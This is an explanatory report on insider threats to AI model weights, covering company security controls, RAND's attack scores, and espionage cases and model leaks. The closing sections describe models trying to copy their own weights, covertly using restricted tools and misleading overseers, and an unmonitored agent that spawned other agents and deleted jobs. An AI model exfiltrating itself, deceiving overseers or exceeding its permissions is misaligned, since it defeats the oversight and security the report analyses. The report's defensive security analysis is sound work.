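The remaining four controls mainly protect against someone who has stolen an employee's credentials. They require a physical security key, an approved device, an approved network location and, for the most powerful cloud accounts, a new login every hour. An employee using a company laptop at work meets all four conditions without trying. The controls would help more in a case like Chang Liu's, in which Apple alleges that a former employee could still reach its files weeks after he left.

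Anthropic still does not claim that ASL-3 protects against all insiders. The February report says the protections cover "unsophisticated insiders" but not sophisticated ones, and rud.is found the same exclusion in August. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The term is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes nearly everyone who could copy the weights during ordinary work. The controls still apply to these employees, but Anthropic does not claim that they would prevent such an employee from stealing the weights.

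Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, explains in its changelog why the exclusion is now broader. Anthropic argues that a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons would involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's safeguards is more likely than theft to make this possible. Anthropic adds that few employees could steal a model, so they do not change the risk much.

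The first reason is fairly persuasive as a comparison of likelihoods. The second is weaker, because one successful thief could publish the file and give many people an unguarded model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Under them, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, even malicious employees with the most access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

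In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems will reach that threshold as soon as early 2027. That could be before a major hardening of its internal systems, which it is targeting for 1 July 2027.

OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to storage holding sensitive research weights needed approval from more than one person. It also said that its research environment could connect only to approved internet destinations. A list of approved destinations would block an upload to a personal account, but it doesn't limit how much data can go to a destination on the list, so it offers no protection if one of those is unsafe. OpenAI's description is more than two years old, and the details may have changed.

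Google DeepMind has tied its security targets to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI development and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. These are recommendations, so they do not show which controls Google has in place. The SL2 recommendation also largely does not address insiders.

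### Would the controls slow research too much?

Researchers at AI companies compete on speed, and every approval or isolated network slows them down. The hardest case is training one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange very large amounts of data. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves in different buildings could not connect directly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention carrying training updates between sites on physical media once a day.

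Anthropic shared some of these doubts. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, but had put much less effort into the physical security those environments would need.

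Much research can avoid the strictest rules. In the SL5 design, AI agents run their experiments outside the enclaves, on a network where code needs less review. A researcher who only needs a model's answers does not need its weights, and using an interface may even save time. The burden is heavier for researchers who train models or study their internals. They are also the people best placed to steal a model, and any arrangement that supervises them closely will slow their work.

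### Can a company keep track of every copy?

A cap protects only the systems it covers, and companies tend to accumulate many copies of their weights. Training software regularly saves snapshots called checkpoints so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saved a 1 TB checkpoint every six hours and deleted none would leave 360 copies. The early ones would be poor models, but the last few would be nearly as good as the finished one. A company may also keep versions at several levels of precision and place copies in many data centres to serve customers.

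Some of those data centres belong to other companies, because Anthropic sells access to Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a public critique, pointed out that the company's earlier policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which it takes to include teams at those three cloud companies. The objection is a serious one because a host controls the building and the machines. Confidential computing is the obvious answer, but the gap in its protection against physical attack matters most when the host has physical access to the machines.

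RAND advised centralising all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. That is easier for a model used internally than for one with millions of customers. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres as it builds more of its own.

### Can anyone check what the companies say?

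Outsiders mostly have to take these statements on trust. In its August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten weight controls and did not say which six, according to rud.is. The egress limit may be one of them. Some secrecy is justified because a thief who knew the exact limit would know how slowly to work, but readers cannot tell whether the redacted caveats are minor or serious.

Incidents suggest the caveats can matter. The August report also described an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI or the other agents that the first one started. The company found out because one of them deleted many jobs. Nobody stole weights, but the gap was in monitoring, one of the ten listed controls. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged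 errors in its security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks given that model's abilities, but said the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If a report covers models that can automate AI research and the redactions are significant, an outside reviewer must also see nearly all of the report and publish an assessment. The policy's roughly annual outside review is less useful here because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the protections work.

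Wider auditing may come soon. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller step than completing an audit.

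The value of an audit for weight security will depend on what the auditors are free to test. They would learn little beyond what is already public from reading the company's access policy. They would learn more by giving an employee ordinary approved access and a dummy file as large as the real weights, then measuring how much of it gets past the boundary before someone intervenes. The SL5 draft includes a requirement of this kind, taken from NIST's catalogue of controls, that companies regularly test whether data can get out.

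## Have insiders ever taken terabytes, and how have weights leaked?

An insider may have taken terabytes, but no court has established that one did. The two best candidates worked for American intelligence agencies. Harold Martin, a contractor, kept a huge collection of files at home, and Joshua Schulte stole the CIA's hacking tools. Prosecutors charged both under the Espionage Act, which protects national defence information, so neither is a trade-secret case. Two well-documented leaks of model weights involved much smaller files, and in both the developer had distributed the copy that leaked.

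### Harold Martin's 50 terabytes

FBI agents searched Martin's home in Maryland on 27 August 2016 and seized six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), prosecutors conservatively estimated that the devices held 50 terabytes of data.

That figure covers all the data he had, not just what he stole. Prosecutors expected much of it to be national defence information, but told the court that officials still had to determine its source and whether it was classified. Some of it was probably ordinary software, personal files and duplicates. Martin was studying for a doctorate in information security, and his devices showed heavy use of virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose files can run to tens of gigabytes each.

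Martin pleaded guilty in March 2019. In his plea agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III*, 2019), he admitted stealing a "vast quantity" of paper and digital material from his workplaces, starting in the late 1990s. The agreed facts do not give the amount in bytes. They describe 20 classified documents, the oldest from August 1996 and the newest dated 17 August 2016, so he was still taking documents in the ten days before the search.

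He admitted one count of wilfully retaining national defence information, and prosecutors promised to seek dismissal of the rest. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Federal Times' *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents* reported that the prosecution and the defence agreed there was no evidence he meant to pass the material to anyone. His case is therefore good evidence that an insider can remove a great deal over a long time, but not that he could have delivered it to a buyer.

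He took the material over about two decades. Spread evenly over that time, even the full 50 TB comes to about 7 GB a day, less than the 10 GB daily cap in the earlier example. The real pace must have been uneven, since a typical hard drive of the late 1990s held only a few gigabytes. A cap on network traffic also would not have counted anything he carried out by hand.

A thief could not collect a model's weights over two decades the way Martin collected documents, each of which was worth something by itself, whatever year he took it. At 7 GB a day, copying a 1 TB weight file would take about five months, and every piece would have to come from the same version of the model, because pieces of different versions generally do not fit together. The developer might replace the model before the thief finished.

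Martin's work gave him most of the access he needed. He worked for at least seven contractors, which assigned him to a series of government agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge*. But prosecutors alleged in a filing that one of his top-secret documents was a plan for an operation he was not directly involved in and had no need to know about. Neither that filing nor the plea agreement explains how he got digital files past his employers' controls.

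### The CIA's hacking tools

Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds tools to break into foreign computer networks. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing the center's internal documents under the name Vault 7. That October, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016.

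The top of that range is almost 190 times the bottom. The CIA could not narrow it because the centre's development network, DevLAN, did not monitor user activity. A redacted version of the task force's report became public after it was used as evidence in court, according to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

Unlike Martin, Schulte took files he was no longer authorised to access. In April 2016 he gave himself administrator rights over a project he had just left. His managers noticed and decided to remove administrator rights from all the developers. But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. On the evening of 20 April he used that session to restore his access and copy backups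 of the centre's entire archive of tools.

The first jury deadlocked in 2020 on the counts about the theft. A second jury convicted the former CIA employee in July 2022 of four counts of espionage, four of computer hacking and one of lying to the FBI. The judge later threw out an obstruction charge but mostly upheld the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). His 40-year sentence also covers offences involving child sexual abuse images.

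The copying seems to have been quick. In the transcript of the second trial, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022), the prosecutor Michael Lockard told jurors in his closing argument that Schulte restored his access, copied the backups and reversed his changes between 5:30 and about 6 p.m. A closing argument is not evidence, but Lockard was summarising an expert witness's presentation.

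The timing allows a rough check on the CIA's range:

180 GB ÷ 30 minutes = 100 MB per second

34 TB ÷ 30 minutes ≈ 19 GB per second

The first speed is ordinary for a hard drive, but the second is far beyond what one can reach. Lockard also said that Schulte's changes had erased about an hour and a half of his activity on the network. Even if the copying ran for all of that time, 34 TB would require 6.3 GB per second, faster than any portable drive of 2016. So if the prosecution had the timing right, Schulte probably took hundreds of gigabytes, not tens of terabytes. The CIA made its estimate almost five years before this trial and said it was making educated assumptions about the scope and timing of the loss.

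How the files left the building is still unclear. Schulte, who represented himself, told the jury that his workstation's logs showed no external drive and that the government had never said which device he used, according to Courthouse News' *Espionage retrial of accused 'Vault 7' leaker moves to jury deliberations*. Lockard conceded that investigators had found no record of the copy command. But he argued that the backups were copied while Schulte had access to them, that Schulte had deleted other records from that evening, and that the material WikiLeaks published contained the same errors as the backups.

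The jury accepted that Schulte stole the files and sent them to WikiLeaks, but it did not have to decide how he carried them out. He seems most likely to have used a drive. The CIA task force found that DevLAN had no effective controls on removable media, and prosecutors said Schulte bought equipment for connecting large drives to his home computer. They also said he had sent everything to WikiLeaks from home by 5 May, 15 days after the copying. Sending 180 GB in that time requires an average upload speed of about 1 Mbit/s, but 34 TB would require 210 Mbit/s, which few home connections could have sustained in 2016.

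The task force also judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools. The folder took up several terabytes, about as much as the weights of a large model in 2026. One reason for the judgment was that the folder's size "made it harder to export", which fits RAND's argument that large files favour the defender. But Gold was also better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to exploit. Because the task force relied on all three reasons, its assessment doesn't show how much the size mattered.

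| | Martin | Schulte |
|---|---|---|
| Largest figure | 50 TB | 34 TB |
| What it measures | All data on the seized devices, before officials had reviewed it | Upper end of a CIA estimate of the theft, made without monitoring records |
| What the case established | By guilty plea: he stole a "vast quantity" and unlawfully kept 20 listed documents | By jury verdict: he stole the backups and sent them to WikiLeaks |
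| Time taken | About two decades | Half an hour to copy, by the prosecution's account, and up to 15 days to send |

### Would the same thefts work on weights?

The CIA's lower figure for Schulte's theft, 180 GB, is the more useful one here. It is more than seven times the size of Xiaolang Zhang's 24 GB transfer at Apple, but less than a fifth of a 1 TB weight file. At the pace the prosecution described, copying 1 TB would have taken Schulte about 2.8 hours, so he could plausibly have done it in one evening if the destination had enough space.

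Schulte also copied backups rather than the main tool archive. An AI company has to restrict its backups and old checkpoints as tightly as its main weight store. It has to count its administrators too, because a list of 20 people with permission to read the weights is misleading if several administrators can add themselves to it.

DevLAN shows that isolating a network can fail to stop an insider from stealing its data. Courthouse News described the servers Schulte copied from as offline, yet their contents reached WikiLeaks within weeks. The draft SL5 standard would also keep the most sensitive weights on a network with no outside connection, so its rules on drives and on working in pairs matter as much as the isolation.

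The CIA's experience is limited evidence about a well-defended company, though. The task force found that DevLAN's users shared administrator passwords and that the network lacked safeguards the CIA already had on its main computer system. Schulte did not have to get past an egress limit or a second person's approval, so his theft shows what an insider can do without those controls but does not test whether they work.

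Both men held government security clearances, and Martin kept his for more than two decades while working for several contractors. The SL5 draft expresses doubt about private companies' vetting, and these cases suggest that government vetting would not remove the problem either.

Stolen code and documents can also remain useful after damage that would ruin a model. According to the prosecution, a fault in the backup program had left gaps in the files Schulte took, and WikiLeaks needed about ten months to prepare them for publication. The material it published still forced the CIA to replace many of its tools.

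### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta said it would approve applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The weights spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another.

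At two bytes per parameter, the largest version is about 130 GB. Meta had also released versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, which bring the total to about 236 GB. That is somewhat more than the CIA's lower figure for Schulte and about a quarter of a 1 TB file.

In an interview with The Verge, shawwn (2023), an independent AI researcher, gave the clearest account of where the copy came from. He had started the BitTorrent download, which was going to take more than 16 hours, when he noticed a working download link among the files. He concluded that Meta had sent the link to the leaker and that the leaker had included it by accident. The link delivered 220 MB per second from Meta's servers, fast enough to fetch all 236 GB in about 18 minutes.

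He publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He took another 90 minutes to put a full copy on a commercial storage service, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded it from there.

Shawwn reasonably inferred from the link that the leaker did not work for Meta, because Meta sent such links to approved applicants. He expected that Meta could identify the applicant by checking the link against its records. Identifying the leaker might have deterred others, but it could not have recovered the copies.

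Shawwn estimated that the largest version of the model would run on a single NVIDIA A100 processor, which cost about $2 an hour to rent. Users had complained that the model's output was poor, and he blamed the default settings in Meta's code. The model worked well once he changed a few of them. An engineer with some experience could therefore get good results from the files without help from Meta.

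In June 2023, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak, asking how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what had stopped them from passing the model on (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread.

Their criticism also matters legally, because a company that claims its weights are a trade secret but sends them to many outsiders would have to persuade a court that its vetting and licence terms were reasonable protection. This mattered less to Meta after July 2023, when it released its next model, Llama 2, for general download.

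### Miqu and the early-access customer

A Mistral model leaked in January 2024. A link to a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan, and users who tested it suspected that Mistral had made it. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. This is the company's own account, and no court has tested it.

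Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The "70B" in its name stands for 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The leaked version was smaller because it was quantised, meaning its parameters were rounded to take up less space. At half a byte per parameter, it would be about 35 GB, which an employee could copy to a drive in about six minutes at 100 MB/s.

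The rounding had cut the file size without making the model useless, as with the 4-bit copies of much larger models in 2026. In most early tests by users, the copy matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, it beat every model except GPT-4.

Mensch said the leaked version was also watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark of its origin. A watermark can help a developer recognise its model or trace a copy to a customer. Like Meta's download links, it helps only after a leak, and it does not stop anyone from running the model.

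The customer's employee is closer to the insiders in the court cases than the LLaMA leaker was. The employee had access through a job at a company Mistral trusted, as a contractor or a partner's engineer might. The LLaMA leaker, if Shawwn is right, was an applicant who had permission to download the files but no role inside Meta. Neither had to break into a weight store, because Mistral and Meta had already sent the weights outside their own systems.

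The controls that AI companies describe for their own staff would have done little in either case. An egress limit has to allow authorised deliveries, and a second approver would presumably have approved them. The 2026 incidents involving Anthropic's contractors and OpenAI's conference room were different, and neither company reported losing weights.

Blumenthal and Hawley asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an interface, or letting them run LLaMA in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either would have kept the leaker from getting the file. But an interface would have made LLaMA less useful for research that needs the weights. A customer like Mistral's might also have to send confidential data to the developer's servers to use an interface, which is one reason companies ask for their own copy of a model.

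## Which insider routes to weights has no prosecution tested?

Prosecutors have proved that insiders can copy documents, source code and, in one espionage case, a large archive of backups, but not that a data-centre technician, a customer or a pair of colluding colleagues could get a large file out. None of the cases described so far concerned model weights. In the closest case to a bribed employee, a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $1 million in 2020 to install malware, but the employee reported him.

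The table below compares these routes with the attack vectors listed in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A route counts as tested only if a guilty plea or a verdict established that an insider used it to take information out of the employer's control. An indictment or a civil complaint is not enough.

| Route | Closest entry on RAND's list | Status | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee copies files the job allows them to open | Bribes and cooperation | Tested only for small files | Ding (verdict); Tan and Xiang (pleas) |
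| Administrator copies a stored archive | Expanding illegitimate access | Tested, at the CIA | Schulte (verdict) |
| Cloud or data-centre worker uses physical access | Direct physical access; vendors with access | Untested | Zhang, who took a small server from his own employer |
| Partner or customer passes on a lawful copy | Additional, less secure copies | Untested in court, though weights have leaked this way | LLaMA and Miqu |
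| Insider lets outside attackers in | Bribes and cooperation | Untested beyond an attempt | Kriuchkov (plea) |
| Insiders together defeat two-party authorisation | None | Untested | Ghandali and Khosravi (indictment) |
| State places a recruit | Candidate placement | Untested | Hanjuan Jin, a loose fit |
| State or criminals coerce an employee | Extortion | Untested | None |
| AI agent misuses staff permissions | Prompt-triggered code execution, in part | Untested | None |

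The first row is only a loose match. RAND's "bribes and cooperation" covers people whom an adversary pays or persuades, including disgruntled staff who already want to help. Linwei Ding copied Google's documents for his own benefit, and RAND has no separate entry for insiders who act for themselves.

### What RAND's scores measure

RAND gives each attack vector five scores, one for each class of attacker from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of the most capable states). A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each higher score adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. OC1 and OC2 share a column below because their scores are the same for all of these vectors.

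| Attack vector | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human intelligence** | | | | |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Physical access** | | | | |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
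| Planting portable devices | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Suppliers** | | | | |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A 4 does not mean that a criminal gang has a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a model. RAND asked about an average technology company with only basic protection, equivalent to SL1. It also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if other steps remained. Suppose a theft takes three steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success and independent of the others. Then

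chance that one operation succeeds = 0.7³ = 0.343, or about 34 percent

chance that at least one of three operations succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.343)³ ≈ 72 percent

The bribery scores describe the person offering the bribe, not the employee. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and RAND scored each vector for whichever member of the class was best at it. OC3's score of 4 therefore describes something like a well-funded gang approaching staff, not the odds that an engineer working alone could steal weights.

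The scores come from RAND's interviews with 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They gave estimates, commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the human-intelligence scores may be based on a few opinions.

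Some experts offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND also disregarded any estimate that documented attacks contradicted. This probably raised scores more often than it lowered them, because it is easier to find a case showing that an attack is feasible than one showing that it isn't.

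The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers on human intelligence, physical access and suppliers varied widely. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore least certain for recruitment and physical intrusion by states, where court cases are least useful for settling the disagreement.

No later study seems to have revised the scores for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same method in 2026, but their experts rated routes to algorithmic insights. They list seduction as a separate vector and drop organisationally approved access. They refer readers to an appendix for their full scores, but it covers compartmentalisation and contains no scores, so readers cannot compare the two sets. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft standard on RAND's top class of attacker but do not rescore the vectors.

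### Administrators and data-centre staff

Most insiders in the trade-secret cases copied files that their employers had allowed them to open. An administrator may also control other people's access and run the systems that store, back up and monitor files. Joshua Schulte was convicted after he used administrator rights to copy the CIA's backups, even though his managers had already tried to take those rights away. His case is consistent with RAND's score of 5 for "expanding illegitimate access" from OC3 upwards.

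None of the trade-secret defendants described so far ran the software that monitored them, so these cases don't show whether the administrator of a security system could disable a control before a colleague noticed.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) mentions another administrator, Terry Childs, who was San Francisco's principal network engineer and denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. His case was about control rather than copying, but it shows how much an organisation can depend on one administrator, which is a problem for any rule that assumes somebody else can step in.

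Workers at a cloud provider or data centre may have no account on the AI developer's systems, but they can reach the machines. The developer does not hire or supervise them. RAND notes that maintenance and cleaning staff can have enough access too. It cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank to install devices that record keystrokes.

None of the prosecuted cases matches this route, though two are close. Harold Martin stole from government agencies while working for contractors, so there is already a conviction for theft by another company's staff. Xiaolang Zhang admitted taking a small server and two circuit boards from Apple's lab, which shows that an employee can carry hardware out. But Martin was not looking after machines that held somebody else's secrets, and Zhang took equipment from his own workplace. RAND also describes a robbery at a Chicago data centre in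 which attackers overpowered a guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, but the robbers were outsiders, and RAND reports the loss of thousands of dollars of equipment, not data.

A stolen drive is useful only if the thief can decrypt it. RAND scores direct physical access at 3 for OC3, but it scores penetrating protected hardware at 1 for OC3 and only 3 for OC5. A dishonest technician would therefore face a harder task if the developer kept its weights readable only inside such hardware. Current AI chips do not yet fully provide that protection.

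Suppliers can also give attackers access unintentionally. RAND notes that attackers based in China used a subcontractor's stolen credential to breach the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected tens of millions of background-check records. Because the subcontractor was a victim, the case is better evidence about outside hackers than about disloyal staff.

### Partners with lawful copies

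A customer or research partner who already has the weights only has to make one more copy, on a system the developer may be unable to monitor. LLaMA and Miqu both seem to have leaked this way, but neither leak led to a prosecution that would have established what happened.

A partner would be harder to prosecute than Ding because the partner would have received the file with permission. Ding's employer could say that he had moved its documents somewhere they were never supposed to be.

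RAND lists five environments that need protection, including one where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. RAND's score for exploiting extra, less secure copies rises from 3 at OC3 to 5 at OC4. A developer whose partner runs a copy has to trust the partner's staff as well as its own, even when that copy is no less secure than the original.

Pressure can also work on a whole organisation, which RAND calls organisational leverage. For example, an investor might promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access to sensitive systems. RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese company Huawei used legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets. Even if proved, the accusation would be little evidence of what an individual employee could do, because it concerns a company's conduct.

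RAND's last human-intelligence vector covers executives who knowingly grant access, often in secret. Its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used with court permission to monitor internet traffic. The example is weak because it shows that organisations give outsiders access to sensitive data, but not that anyone has stolen anything that way.

### The bribe at Tesla

Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer, a hacking offence, not trade-secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, he and others spent five weeks in the summer of 2020 trying to recruit an employee of a large company to put their malware on its network. They planned to use the malware to copy data and threaten to disclose it unless the company paid.

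Kriuchkov travelled from Russia to California, then made many trips to Nevada to recruit the employee, offering payment in Bitcoin. After meeting him, the employee told the company, which promptly contacted the FBI. The department did not name the company, but Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) identified it as Tesla and reported that the offer was $1 million. According to SecurityWeek, the judge sentenced Kriuchkov to 10 months in custody and ordered him to pay about $14,825 for the time the company had spent on the investigation.

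Under this plan, the employee would not have copied any files. An insider like Ding has to find and collect the material himself, but malware can do this for people on another continent. The malware still has to send the data out, so an egress limit would slow outside attackers as much as it would slow an employee.

The plea is good evidence that criminals will offer an insider a lot of money for access. RAND's definition of OC3 allows an outside group up to $1 million for a whole operation, and Kriuchkov offered that much to one person. But nobody installed the malware, so the case doesn't show whether it would have worked. The conspirators also needed only enough sensitive data to frighten the company into paying, while a thief who wants to run a model needs nearly all of its weights. One refused bribe is consistent with RAND's score of 4, which leaves a 20 to 40 percent chance of failure.

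An insider can also let attackers in by accident, and RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm. In 2008, malware got into the US Defense Department's systems from a USB device that someone had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them.

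In the largest of RAND's examples by data volume, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data to outsiders in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations, because an access token covered more data than intended. That is enough space for 24 copies of Kimi K3. RAND does not say that anyone downloaded the data.

### Two insiders against a two-person rule

Two-party authorisation is meant to stop a single dishonest employee, so the obvious way around it is for two employees to collude. RAND's list does not include this route. A rough calculation shows how much the second person's independence matters.

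Take the earlier example of 20 people with access to the weights, each with an invented 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. If they decide independently,

chance that at least two attempt it ≈ (20 × 19 ÷ 2) × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0002 percent

That is about a thousandth of the 0.2 percent chance that at least one does. Now suppose that anyone who decides to steal has a 1 in 10 chance of winning over the colleague who has to approve the request:

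chance of a successful pair ≈ 20 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.02 percent

The risk is about a hundred times higher than if the two people's decisions were independent, but still a tenth of the risk without a second person. Friendship, marriage or a shared recruiter could raise the 1 in 10 figure.

Some cases allege that people worked together, but none of these groups had to get past such a rule. Prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali, her husband and her sister shared files from several chip companies. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, after he had left, used the work computer of a former colleague, Yu-Ting Peng. In both accounts, the other people provided a device or a view of a screen, or took more files, and nobody needed a colleague to approve a request and then keep quiet about it.

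Several insiders have been convicted of conspiracy, but a co-conspirator need not work at the company. These convictions therefore do not show that two employees could defeat a control that requires two employees to act together.

### Recruits placed or coerced by a state

Candidate placement means training someone before they join an organisation and helping them become a strong candidate for a sensitive role. RAND's scores for it rise from 1 at OC3 to 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5, a steeper increase than for bribery. Placement is slow and expensive, but a state can prepare people before choosing a target because many employers look for similar qualifications.

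Most of the prosecuted insiders do not appear to have been placed by a state. They tended to take files around the time they changed jobs or started companies. A judge found that Ding had hoped to make money from the Chinese government, but did not find that it had sent him to Google. Haitao Xiang's guilty plea to conspiracy to commit economic espionage concerns whom he meant to benefit, and does not establish that a state arranged his job at Monsanto. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, has not been convicted, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign state.

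RAND's only corporate example of a placed insider is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer who it says was accused of sending confidential material to China. A judge convicted her of trade-secret theft in 2012 but acquitted her of economic espionage, so her case doesn't establish that a state placed her. The other examples, Kim Philby in British intelligence and Marcus Klingberg at an Israeli biological research institute, are spies who passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

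Ana Montes worked for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and RAND says that Cuba recruited her because of her political views. These cases show that a state can keep a source for years inside an organisation that vets its staff far more thoroughly than most companies do. They are weaker evidence about weight theft, because a thief could not gather weights little by little over many years, as Martin did with documents.

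RAND notes that an adversary recruiting an employee can lie about its identity and choose a story that suits that person, such as a campaign to slow AI progress. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help what looks like a good cause.

Coercion has even less of a court record. RAND scores extortion at 4 for OC3 because even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them. States can also threaten relatives. RAND cites an accusation that Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers, and reports that China has intimidated exiles and others abroad. Neither example involves a company's files, and none of the convictions described so far rests on a finding that someone had forced the employee to steal.

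Vetting is the main defence against a placed recruit. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, from baseline checks to interviews with the candidate and their references, along with closer monitoring and restrictions after the person leaves. Vetting would protect less against coercion, because an employee who was honest when hired can come under pressure later.

### AI agents with staff permissions

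AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and companies increasingly give them permissions that only staff used to have. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that this makes the agents insiders. They count as an insider anything that has authorised access and takes actions that can cause harm, intentionally or not. They focus on US government agencies and contractors, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that works on an AI company's servers.

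In research settings, models have tried to copy their own weights, covertly use restricted tools and mislead their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it may not carry over to ordinary use. In 2026, AI developers also disclosed real incidents in which their agents took unauthorised actions.

For weight theft, the risk from AI insiders differs from the risk posed by people, although the memo calls the two "functionally indistinguishable". An agent cannot walk out with a drive. It would have to send the file over a network, persuade a person to help or misuse equipment it controls, so an egress limit covers more of an agent's options than a human employee's. But an agent may already work inside the data centre, where software can load a terabyte in minutes. The threat of prison will not deter it, and a company may run thousands of copies of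 it.

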